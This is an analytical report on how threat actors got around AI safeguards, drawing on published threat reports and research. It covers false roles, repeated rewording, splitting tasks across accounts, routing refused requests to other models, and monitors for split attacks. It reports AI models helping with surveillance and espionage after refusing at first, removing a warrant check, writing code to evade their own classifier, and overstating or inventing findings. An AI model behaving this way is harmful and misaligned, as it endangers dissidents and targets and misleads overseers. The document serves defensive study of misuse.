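The Russian-speaking operator at the radio station in the Central African Republic used neutral wording for office management. The operator had Claude write criteria for scoring the staff's articles, then asked which employees to keep and which to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the criteria, the operator gave it neutral labels and kept the scoring. Anyone who compared the two versions could still see what Claude had objected to.

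The same operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, a much more dangerous request. Claude refused, and the operator switched to attributing claims to anonymous sources. This refusal changed what the operation produced, but it is less clear whether it protected anyone, because Anthropic does not say whether the people were still identifiable in the new version. The rest of the operation continued, with daily FM radio broadcasts and forged documents attributed to the country's defence ministry and gendarmerie.

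A student at a Chinese police academy asked Claude to process material and write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Claude refused, but further prompting was enough to get working guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The guidance grouped them by measure, such as stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive interviews, and watching their movements and communications. Anthropic doesn't describe the further prompts, so the student may have invented a better purpose, softened the wording or just insisted.

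The Chinese case is the most worrying of those in which a model refused at first and then complied. The model's guidance named people and set out what the state should do to them, so the harmful purpose was still visible in the answer. The operators in Malaysia could at least argue that their milder wording described a milder product.

Other refusals held. Claude declined several requests for help with covert interrogation and large-scale creation of fake personas from the operator who was recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria. Anthropic does not describe how hard the operator pushed, so it is hard to tell how strong these refusals were. Claude also did much of the related work. It drafted recruitment messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they came in and picked out people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble or separation from their families. It also played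 an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing.

Similarly, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two linked Iranian surveillance units, but often helped with the software they used for surveillance. A request to repair a database mentions neither a victim nor a harmful act, unlike a request to profile a dissident. Refusals in these cases were generally firmest when the victim and the act appeared together, though the police academy student's ten names are a serious exception.

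Some users did not need a disguise and gave Claude roles that were close to the truth. A local state security bureau in China wrote a staff manual with instructions for having Claude play an intelligence analyst serving the state. Another Chinese operation, which Anthropic believes with medium confidence was a government contractor, gave Claude the role of a senior analyst working for the Chinese government. Claude produced briefings that listed dissidents and ethnic minorities as threats to stability, and some of the briefings recommended action that only a state could take.

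Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" in the police and state security cases, and that in one of them Claude complied over many sessions without intervention. One possible reason is that the requests looked like routine office work, with templates, daily deadlines and official vocabulary. If so, the users benefited from neutral wording without trying, because their bureaucracy already described repression in neutral terms.

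### How much skill a disguise takes

The cases only partly support the idea that disguise takes some skill, which is suggested by Anthropic's view that open malice often indicates an unsophisticated actor. Claiming to be a student or a contestant requires no technical knowledge and is easy to think of. The hacker linked to China came up with the contest story right after a refusal, in the same interaction.

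A false role does not have to be very convincing. The people behind a Chinese project to intercept torpedoes claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. Claude wrote them a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, even though it was in Chinese, which did not fit that role. Anthropic believes the proposal was meant for the Chinese navy. It does not say whether the false role made any difference.

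Knowledge of a field makes a cover story more convincing. UNC2814 could describe the kind of device it was studying, the material it had already extracted and the class of flaw it was looking for, as a real auditor would. A beginner claiming the same job might struggle to ask a question that fitted it. But UNC2814 needed that knowledge for the research anyway, so the disguise added almost nothing to the skill required. Tools can also supply expertise. Google saw threat actors experimenting with a free add-on for Claude that contains lessons from more than 85,000 real software flaws and steers the model to analyse code like an experienced specialist. Google describes the add-on as a way to get better analysis, and there is no evidence yet that it also makes refusals less likely.

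Users who lack the knowledge and imagination to disguise a request well can keep rewording it. Suppose that a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and that each new wording is an independent attempt. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 52% for seven attempts. If the developer raises the refusal rate to 99%, the user needs 69 attempts for an even chance, which is tedious by hand but easy to automate.

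Real attempts are not independent. A model that recognises the underlying task may refuse every version of it, and a user who finds a cover story that works may never be refused again. Repeated refusals can also alert investigators. If each refusal had a 2% chance of doing so, 7 refusals would alert an investigator 13% of the time and 69 would do so 75% of the time. A higher refusal rate therefore also makes detection more likely, but only if someone is watching the account and the user cannot easily replace it.

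One Chinese AI company that was copying Claude's abilities sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its step-by-step reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company then used the techniques that had worked in a larger campaign. The high refusal rate was no protection, because the company needed only a few successes and could repeat them. Testing this way required many accounts' worth of access and staff who could organise it systematically, so it is easier for an organisation than for a lone beginner.

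Google gave a more reassuring judgement in May 2026, writing that threat actors had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" against the core security logic of frontier models, the most advanced ones. The statement covers early 2026 and comes from a passage on attacks against the software around AI models, such as the add-ons and connectors that businesses install. Google said attackers had turned to this software because the models themselves were hard to compromise. The same report lists expert roles as a way to steer models past safeguards that would otherwise block a malicious request.

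The two findings are compatible, because a threat actor who claims a false role can get an answer without any breakthrough. The safeguard remains in place but acts on false information. Google's judgement offers some reassurance about techniques that would disable a model's safeguards altogether, but it is little evidence of how often a model still refuses when given a plausible excuse.

Google says it has since used these cases to strengthen both Gemini and its classifiers so that they refuse this kind of request, but it has published no figures on the effect. Such training also has limits, because treating every mention of a security contest as suspicious would fail the many people who really enter them, and the hackers could switch to another story.

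## Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts

Attackers who split a task into parts often don't need a cover story, which works only if the model accepts it. For instance, a program for spying on someone's computer needs an installer, somewhere to store files and a way to send them, and honest developers ask for help with all three every day.

Safeguards such as refusals and classifiers are mostly based on the current request and the conversation so far. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps a user who splits up a harmful task. They took questions that leading models refuse and similar questions that the models answer, broke both kinds into pieces and gave the pieces to a widely available classifier. Shown one piece of each kind, the classifier would rate the piece from the refused question as more suspicious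 about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For jailbreaks, the figure was 71%. Training the classifier on examples of each method raised the figures to 76% for the pieces and 89% for jailbreaks, so the pieces were still harder to detect.

### Why the pieces have to be added up

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one malicious user for every 10,000 honest ones, so the odds that a given user is malicious are 1 to 10,000. The user makes ten requests, and malicious users make each of them twice as often as honest users do. If the requests are independent clues, each one doubles the odds:

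- After one request, the odds are 1 to 5,000.
- After ten requests from one account, the odds have doubled ten times, which multiplies them by 1,024. They are now about 1 to 10.
- If the user spreads the ten requests over ten accounts, the odds for each account are still 1 to 5,000.

A company cannot reasonably block users when the odds that they are malicious are 1 to 5,000, because it would turn away 5,000 honest users for each malicious one. Odds of 1 to 10 justify having an investigator review the account, but not an automatic ban, since ten out of eleven such users would be honest. If the requests are spread across ten accounts, the company holds the same evidence but has no reason to combine it.

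Splitting a task and replacing accounts therefore reinforce each other. If a request openly reveals its purpose, the model can refuse it from any account, so new accounts do little to help. Splitting is less effective when someone stays on one account, because the clues build up there. Using both methods keeps every request and every account from attracting notice, and the main cost is the accounts. Ten accounts cost $200 at the $20 price used in the earlier example, or $1 at ten cents each.

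Linking only some of the accounts helps surprisingly little. If the company sorted the ten accounts into two groups of five, the odds for each group would be about 1 to 310, still far from 1 to 10.

But real clues are rarely independent. A professional network tester may make all ten requests during one honest job. If most people who make the first request also make the other nine, an observer learns little more from seeing all ten than from seeing one. Adding up requests works best when each is common among honest users but the combination is rare.

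### What splitting achieved

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI linked the accounts to criminal groups after seeing evidence of the operator's work in a Telegram channel for those groups. When ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code, the operator asked for components instead, such as code that reads data stored by a browser or uploads files. The operator probably assembled these into malware elsewhere.

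Splitting the task got the operator the code, but this may have given them little advantage. OpenAI found no evidence that the code provided anything they could not have got from public sources. That judgement covers the components, not whatever the operator built from them. The operator also made detection easier by using only a few accounts and returning to the same code across conversations. ScopeCreep's developer was more careful, opening a new account for each small improvement, but OpenAI also detected that activity.

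Groups may split a task without intending to avoid detection. In the cluster of Korean-language accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025, each account seemed to concentrate on one job, such as converting a browser extension or configuring a server. The operators may have divided the work to hide its purpose, or they may have been a team whose members each had their own job and login. In either case, a monitor that checks one account at a time misses the larger purpose.

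The Iranian group GTG-30006 used free Claude accounts registered to 16 supposedly separate organisations. It broke its projects into ordinary web-development requests and built fake login pages, a system for delivering malware and a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. The delivery pages offered tools for getting around censorship and were designed to attack only visitors inside Iran, so the likely victims were people trying to avoid the state's controls.

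Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but the group continued the work in later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for these smaller requests. A high refusal rate for direct requests is therefore a poor measure of protection if the user can get the same product in parts. Accounts were also free, so spreading the work across them took little more than the time to register. The group used Claude to build and test its tools, not to run attacks with them, and Anthropic does not say how many people the tools reached.

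A weapons cell in northern Yemen, GTG-87001, achieved less. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers and ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole aim.

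Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the cell's requests. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. There is no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Anthropic does not say what caused the failure, and rocket tests often fail anyway, so the failure cannot be credited to the safeguards. Anthropic banned the cell only after it had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude.

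In the Russian procurement case, GTG-27006, a man who described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses. These included German magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers for use in space and oxygen systems for aircrew. Claude found intermediaries in China and Hong Kong, drafted requests for quotes and helped with tender documents. Anthropic points out that each such request looks like ordinary commerce.

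The emails to suppliers hid who the buyer was, but the manager also had Claude write briefings for his director that openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. The briefings made clear what the quotes were for. Anthropic banned the account and set up monitoring for attempts to return, but it does not say how many of the goods had already reached Russia.

Reading a whole conversation would have helped less with the dating-app network, GTG-15001, because the fraud lay in advertising invented personas as human, which happened outside the conversations. The studio ran more than 4,700 of these personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Claude supplied the conversation, hired workers made the live video calls that convinced customers the app was genuine, and other software charged for messages. The studio had told Claude never to admit to being automated,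 but a role-play service whose customers know they are talking to a machine might give the same instruction.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. It has high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

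The hackers chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework divided each attack into small technical tasks and sent them to separate copies of Claude. It tracked each attack's progress, collected the results and determined the next requests. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and no copy received the full context.

The hackers also claimed to work for legitimate security firms and said that Claude was helping to test a client's defences. Anthropic writes that "the key was role-play", so splitting the attack into small tasks does not fully explain how they got past Claude's refusals. The two methods probably worked better together, because a small task fits a false story more easily than a whole attack does.

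An attack began with Claude mapping the target's network, often while mapping those of several other targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported to a person, who decided whether to go ahead. After a break-in, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems and worked out which systems each one opened. It also searched stolen data and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. It kept written records throughout, which allowed the hackers to resume after a break. Anthropic has evidence that the hackers sometimes handed their access to other teams for longer operations.

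Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and analysing a database, while the person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

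At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match. Anthropic's shorter account of the case originally gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, but the company corrected the error the next day.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. Some of the passwords it reported did not work, and some findings it presented as important were already public. The hackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

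Although each piece had passed on its own, the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, much as in the odds example. By then, the hackers had already broken into some of their targets. Investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as they found them and notifying affected organisations.

### Doubts about the campaign, and later evidence

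Many security specialists were unimpressed. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that one reason was that Anthropic published none of the technical indicators that would have let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. He also noted the low success rate and suggested that Claude's false reports might explain it.

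The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported harsher reactions. One security consultant rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value", and an offensive security specialist complained that little of it was verifiable. Anthropic had not named the openly available hacking tools that the group used. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Meta published such models, so it had a commercial interest in the argument too. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* also reported that several independent security experts had doubts.

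The academics quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* focused on how much the AI had done. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen doubted the 90% figure. She thought people had directed the AI in a mixed operation, and that existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found the splitting of tasks and the invented results believable but thought the account was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the individual attacks trivial but worried that the AI had largely coordinated them itself.

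The argument over the percentage is partly about what to count. Anthropic bases its estimate on the operation's speed, number of requests and patterns of activity, but it does not show the calculation. Counting requests makes the AI's share look large, because choosing a target takes one decision while scanning its network may take thousands of requests. A reader could accept that Claude did 90% of the work and still agree with Mitrokotsa that people were in charge. The missing indicators are a more serious problem, because without them outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account of the break-ins.

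Later evidence has made the general picture more believable. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It adds that GTG-1002 broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, compared with a median of 16. However, dozens of actors whom Anthropic rated as medium-risk used a comparable range, and several low-risk ones used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out, and received the highest possible risk score, because it had an AI agent link the stages of an attack. This supports Wilkes's reading, but it comes from Anthropic's own staff and so does not meet the demand for independent proof.

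By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of hacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Some of those cases include indicators that other organisations can check, and Google has described similar frameworks from its own investigations. None of this establishes how much Claude did in September 2025. But Mitrokotsa also argued more broadly that AI would struggle to link complex stages of an attack without people checking each one. That argument looks much weaker now that AI agents have done nearly all the work in a theft from more than 40 companies.

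### Whether splitting takes skill

Someone who splits a task by hand has to know what the parts are, notice when one is missing or faulty, and fit them together. The people who did this in the published cases mostly knew their field. Many of the Russian-speaking malware operator's requests required detailed knowledge of Windows, although others were routine, such as generating passwords in bulk. According to Anthropic, the Yemeni cell already had experience with the hardware its software was meant to control.

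Splitting a task can also make the answers worse, because the model doesn't know what they are for. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on questions that a model was willing to answer directly, and helped only when the model would otherwise have refused. In a test with 50 difficult biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time when the researchers asked directly, mainly because it refused. The success rate rose to between 45% and 51% when a small, much weaker model that anyone can download split up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, with no expert involved. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing would account for some of the correct answers.

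Agents now split up tasks in real operations as well. GTG-1002's framework divided its attacks automatically, though building the framework took skill. In 2026 Anthropic reported on GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations. Its lead agent divided up the scouting and exploration of networks among many other agents working in parallel. Two members of the group were undergraduates. They were hardly beginners, since one had interned at a security company, but they did not have to plan every step themselves. Free software now provides much of what GTG-1002 had to build.

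The agent directing a split attack does not need to be very capable. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, gave an open-weight model a set of difficult hacking exercises. It solved none of them alone. It solved between 37% and 40% when it directed copies of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, which were not told the overall aim. An ordinary monitor caught these split attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

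The user still has to check whether the assembled parts work. The researchers' system included a tool that tested whether an exercise was solved, and real hacking often provides a similar test, because a stolen password either opens an account or doesn't. A user with little knowledge can keep trying until something works. This is harder with a rocket, because each test uses one up and a failure doesn't show which part was to blame. Splitting a task therefore probably requires the least skill where testing is quick and cheap, and still requires expertise in slow, physical work such as weapons development.

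### Reading whole sessions and accounts

AI companies can respond by judging more of a user's activity at once. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* proposes a separate monitor that follows the whole conversation, and introduces a collection of 4,634 tasks for studying the problem. Such a monitor would be less useful against the Iranian and Yemeni groups, which spread their work over many sessions, than against a user who makes all the requests in one session.

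Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a monitor that covers a user's whole history. It keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, and a classifier judges them together. The more capable of two classifiers had an 86% chance of rating a malicious user as more suspicious than an honest one, up from 71% when it judged requests singly. The less capable one improved only from 76% to 79%, so extra history is of limited use to a classifier that cannot infer the overall task from its parts. Mixing in many harmless requests also caused more false alarms, and the method assumes that users keep the same account.

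Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that looks for split attacks across accounts by grouping similar requests from different users. When a group collects several mildly suspicious requests, a language model examines them together. The monitor caught split attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor did, with almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack on different accounts.

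The main weakness is scale. The researchers mixed in 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew. The invented example had 10,000 honest users for each malicious one. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the real ratio, but a large commercial service has many honest programmers who make similar requests.

Some split tasks cannot be detected, however well a company reads each request. Three new accounts that each ask one harmless question might belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the answers. If nothing else connects the accounts, the company sees the same thing in both cases. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved mathematically that monitoring cannot reliably stop persistent attackers with unlinkable accounts unless it also blocks many honest users.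 They then tested ten monitoring policies, requiring each to block no more than 1% of honest requests for the same kinds of help. Every policy either broke the limits on false alarms or failed to stop the attacks.

Sun and colleagues' result depends on the accounts being unlinkable, but many accounts in the published cases could be linked. They recommend linking accounts more reliably or making new identities harder to obtain. With either measure, honest users would have to give up some privacy or might lose access if they could not prove who they were.

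Even reliable links between accounts are of limited use if the company has not kept the conversations. To hide what its scientists were asking, the research platform that Anthropic blocked in May 2026 had used a service that stores no content. The scientists continued to reach Claude through such services after the ban.

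## Switching to other commercial models and open-weight models

A user blocked by a model's safeguards can switch to another company's model or run an open-weight model on a private computer. Replacing accounts, disguising requests and splitting tasks, by contrast, are ways to keep using the same model.

Threat reports often mention several models in one case without distinguishing users who took a refused request to a more lenient company from those who chose their models for other reasons. A scammer who writes messages with one model and makes pictures with another may never have been refused, and a spy agency may run its own model mainly to keep its work secret.

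### Different models for different jobs

The Chinese dating-app studio split its work among at least three models. Claude held the conversations. A smaller model from another company suggested short replies for the hired workers to send, scored faces for attractiveness and screened photos and voices. An image-editing model made the profile pictures. Anthropic does not report that Claude had refused any of this work, and cost and ability are enough to explain the arrangement. A short suggested reply doesn't need an expensive model, and Claude could not generate images. The Bangladeshi fake-news operator also needed images and probably gave Claude's 1,500 image descriptions to other companies' models.

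OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user who ran an operation praising Russia to audiences in sub-Saharan Africa. The user asked ChatGPT to write image descriptions for Gemini. On another occasion, the user had ChatGPT alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made, and the altered picture became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya.

Using different companies' models for different parts of a task weakens safeguards much as splitting it between accounts does, though that isn't the purpose. The company behind the studio's image editor would have seen the portraits but not the conversations. Companies can connect the parts only by sharing information with one another, as Anthropic did with the other developers in the dating-app case.

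Using several services also gives an operation backups. In December 2025, the Google Threat Intelligence Group noticed criminals publishing malicious instructions for Mac users on the public sharing pages of ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. The pages looked like ordinary advice on a common computer problem. If one company removed its page, the criminals could send victims to another.

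### Taking a refused request elsewhere

The research platform that Anthropic investigated in May 2026 switched models automatically. Many of its users were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Its developers knew that Claude's biological classifier hindered these customers, so they built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. Users didn't have to find a second model or know how to connect to it.

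Anthropic worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told the other affected AI companies. Anthropic's ban kept the operator out for only days, and within weeks the developers were working on the platform using ordinary consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

They also changed the platform to route biology requests to more permissive models. Before releasing the change, they tested it with requests that Claude normally rejects, and the test failed if those requests reached Claude. The scientists would get their answers, and Anthropic would never receive the requests, so its classifier would have nothing to flag.

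Claude wrote much of the code for routing requests. The developers presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals, which honest customers also complain about. Code that routes requests also contains little biology for a classifier to detect.

The chikungunya research continued despite the blocked grant application. Claude helped edit papers from it, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. Anthropic doesn't name the competitor's model or say how useful its answers were, and trained virologists may not have needed much help, so it's hard to tell whether the second model made up for the loss of the first. In a separate case, a bird-flu researcher used Anthropic's weakest models rather than switching to another company's. Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the work.

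The Chinese influence operator in OpenAI's February report is a less certain example of switching. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user already had six lines of attack, including posting negative comments about her, emailing complaints to politicians while posing as foreign residents, and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped asking.

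At the end of October, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it. The report covered five of the six themes, leaving out Inner Mongolia. OpenAI found a small number of posts with a hashtag from the report on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing artwork, along with memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links. None of this appeared to come from OpenAI's models. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so they were probably made with another company's image model.

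OpenAI could not establish whether a model completed the plan, or which one. The user's request already contained most of it. According to one of the user's reports, 300 people were doing this kind of work in a single province, so the staff could easily have finished the plan themselves. The refusal kept some advice from them but may have hindered them very little.

The campaign had little impact anyway. By late November, no YouTube video that OpenAI checked had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. By the user's count, social media companies removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. Those companies could act on the accounts' behaviour regardless of which model, if any, had written the posts.

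In other cases, it isn't clear whether a refusal played any part in the interest in a second model. The Chinese-speaking hackers who used ChatGPT to write phishing emails also looked into automating the work with DeepSeek. They wanted a system that would read web pages, compile a list of targets and write a message likely to interest each one. OpenAI does not say that ChatGPT had refused to help with this. OpenAI could not confirm whether the hackers built the system, or which model they used if they did.

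### Running a model privately

Lakana 360, the platform the consultant in Mali built with Claude, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. A language model then writes an intelligence file on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but at the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes the files.

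A local model rather than Claude writes the files, so Anthropic's ban left the platform in operation. The consequences could be serious, because the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented that Mali's security services have detained and abducted opposition figures and journalists.

An intelligence service has good reasons to build the platform with one model and run it with another. Sending its files to an American company would reveal whom it was watching, and the company could cut it off at any time. Summarising a person's phone records is also much easier than designing a system to collect them for a whole country, so it doesn't need as good a model. Banning the service from the better model therefore does the most good before the software is finished, because afterwards a ban only makes repairs and improvements harder.

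A Chinese defence researcher whom Anthropic calls GTG-17002 also combined Claude with a private model. Account data and flagged content linked the researcher to institutions including the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences. With Claude's help, the researcher built about 16 software modules for jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and suppressing its air defences. The software ranked radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and worked out which to suppress first. Partway through the software's 12 versions, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar and major air bases.

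The researcher ran a self-hosted model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic doesn't say which model this was or what the model did, so the case is weaker evidence than the one from Mali. But the connection would let people use the software with a language model on a network without internet access, and it would keep working after a ban.

Some uses require a model that runs locally. A group of Russian freelancers used Claude to develop software for a drone swarm, with a small language model on board to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. A drone that may lose its radio link can't depend on a company's servers. The group had loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the swarm flew.

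Attackers sometimes use open-weight models hosted by others instead of running them privately. In June 2025 Google identified PROMPTSTEAL, malware that APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, was using against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator and led the victim through a series of questions about pictures. Meanwhile, it queried one such model for commands to gather details of the computer and copy documents. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the hackers. Google had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

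The malware used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models through Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models for other people. It probably did so with stolen access tokens. Alibaba's account rules therefore didn't apply, but Hugging Face could have cancelled the tokens. APT28 had replaced one company that could cut it off with another, though the second may have been less likely to notice the misuse.

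### Criminal chatbots

Criminal forums offer ready-made chatbots to people who want a model without safeguards but can't set one up. By November 2025, Google was describing a more mature market for AI tools, priced much like ordinary software. Many sellers put advertisements in a free version and charged a subscription for extras such as image generation. Almost every notable tool was supposed to help with phishing.

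The Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Xanthorox, an AI service advertised as able to generate malware, ransomware and phishing messages, ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini, connected by free software. Its seller had described it as a custom, self-hosted AI that protected customers' privacy. Customers who thought they were avoiding the big AI companies were therefore sending at least some of their requests to Google, which disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

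Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* describes a security firm's test of the same product. The testers asked for things a criminal might want, including malicious code, information and role-play. They noted that mainstream chatbots refuse to write malicious code, but concluded that people should watch these new tools rather than fear them.

Xanthorox was a wrapper, a service that puts its own interface and instructions around somebody else's model. Wrappers attract sellers because training a competitive model takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The Google Threat Intelligence Group says that threat actors struggle to develop custom models and rely on mature ones such as Gemini. It supports this general judgement with one detailed example, which doesn't show what share of criminal chatbots are wrappers or how many of those use open-weight models. Google is also more likely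 to expose a wrapper that uses Gemini, because a service running an open-weight model on its own machines would leave no Gemini accounts to find.

A wrapper around a commercial model can draw on the model's full ability, but its seller has to keep finding jailbreaks and replacing accounts, and one round of bans can shut it down for every customer. A wrapper around an open-weight model avoids those problems but is only as good as the model inside it. Either kind lets customers with little skill pay to benefit from the seller's skill.

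Other sellers offer access to well-known models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes one who sold keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and another who advertised several models as a cost-effective package. Both sellers were new to the forums, but their posts quickly attracted interest, and other members endorsed them. This demand suggests that many criminals prefer mainstream models with safeguards to criminal chatbots advertised as having none.

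### What switching costs

To switch to another commercial model, a user needs only a new account, perhaps from a reseller, and some time to adapt to the new model. But the new model may also refuse the user's requests, or its developer may notice the user and tell the first company.

Running a model privately removes that risk but requires hardware. A computer has to hold the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training, in fast memory. The Qwen model that PROMPTSTEAL used has 32 billion of them:

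- At two bytes each, the parameters take up 64 gigabytes.
- Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a powerful home computer, though the answers may get slightly worse.
- A model 20 times as large needs 320 gigabytes even when compressed, so the user has to buy or rent specialised machines.

Even 16 gigabytes is far too much to hide inside malware, which probably explains why APT28 used a hosted model. Heavy use also raises the cost of hardware. The dating-app studio's 2.36 million messages in two weeks average about two per second, more than one home computer running a large model could handle. A spy agency, a defence institute or a profitable fraud business can afford the machines. A lone criminal might manage with a small model.

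How much ability a group loses by switching models depends on the task. A propagandist who needs fluent Japanese comments may do just as well with an older or smaller model, since audience size depends mainly on who posts the comments. Switching matters more for long autonomous tasks because small weaknesses add up. If an attack takes 50 steps and any failed step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the attack 61% of the time, while one that is right 97% of the time completes it 22% of the time. Real agents can notice some errors and try again, which narrows the difference, but a model that makes more mistakes is usually also worse at noticing them.

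### How much time a safeguard can gain

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models, which companies offer only through their own or their partners' services. This gap limits how long safeguards on closed models can delay a threat actor. Suppose closed models can first carry out a harmful task in January and an open-weight model can do it in July. Even if every closed model had perfect safeguards, the actor would only have to wait six months to use the open-weight model.

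Few safeguards are perfect. If G is the gap and L is the time the actor takes to get past the safeguards on some closed model, then:

delay = the smaller of L and G

An actor who finds a working cover story after a week is delayed by only a week, however long the gap before the open-weight model arrives. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an actor has a 30% chance of getting through each month. The average delay is about 2.9 months, and about 12% of such actors never get through and have to wait for the open-weight model. If better safeguards cut the monthly chance to 10%, the average delay rises to 4.7 months and the share who have to wait rises to 53%. No improvement can raise the average above six months, because the open-weight model is available by then.

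The limit applies to actors who can use the open-weight model as soon as it appears. Someone without the hardware or knowledge to run it may wait longer, until a criminal service offers it or computers become cheaper. The gap also varies by task. An open-weight model might match the best closed models at translation but still be well behind at finding software flaws. The threat reports do not measure the gap for the tasks they describe.

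The delay would last that long only if all closed models had good safeguards. If only one company refuses, the actor just has to wait until a more permissive competitor's model has the same ability. The life-sciences platform already had a competitor's model available, so Claude's refusals caused almost no delay for any task that model could do.

A six-month delay can still be useful. It applies to each new ability, so people who depend on open-weight models remain six months behind as long as the gap stays the same. During that time, software companies can use the better models to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. The benefit is smaller where nobody can use the time to prepare, as with a dissident under surveillance in Mali, who gains little beyond the delay itself.

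Weak safeguards can also narrow the gap between leading commercial models and open-weight ones. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used fake accounts to collect transcripts of Claude's reasoning, which helped train three generations of Qwen. Anthropic's own experiments found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers hardly mention those subjects. The finding is plausible despite Anthropic's commercial interest, because better general reasoning helps with almost any task. The stronger model's safeguards don't carry over. If Alibaba releases such a model's weights, everyone else gets its abilities sooner.

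### Why so many actors came back

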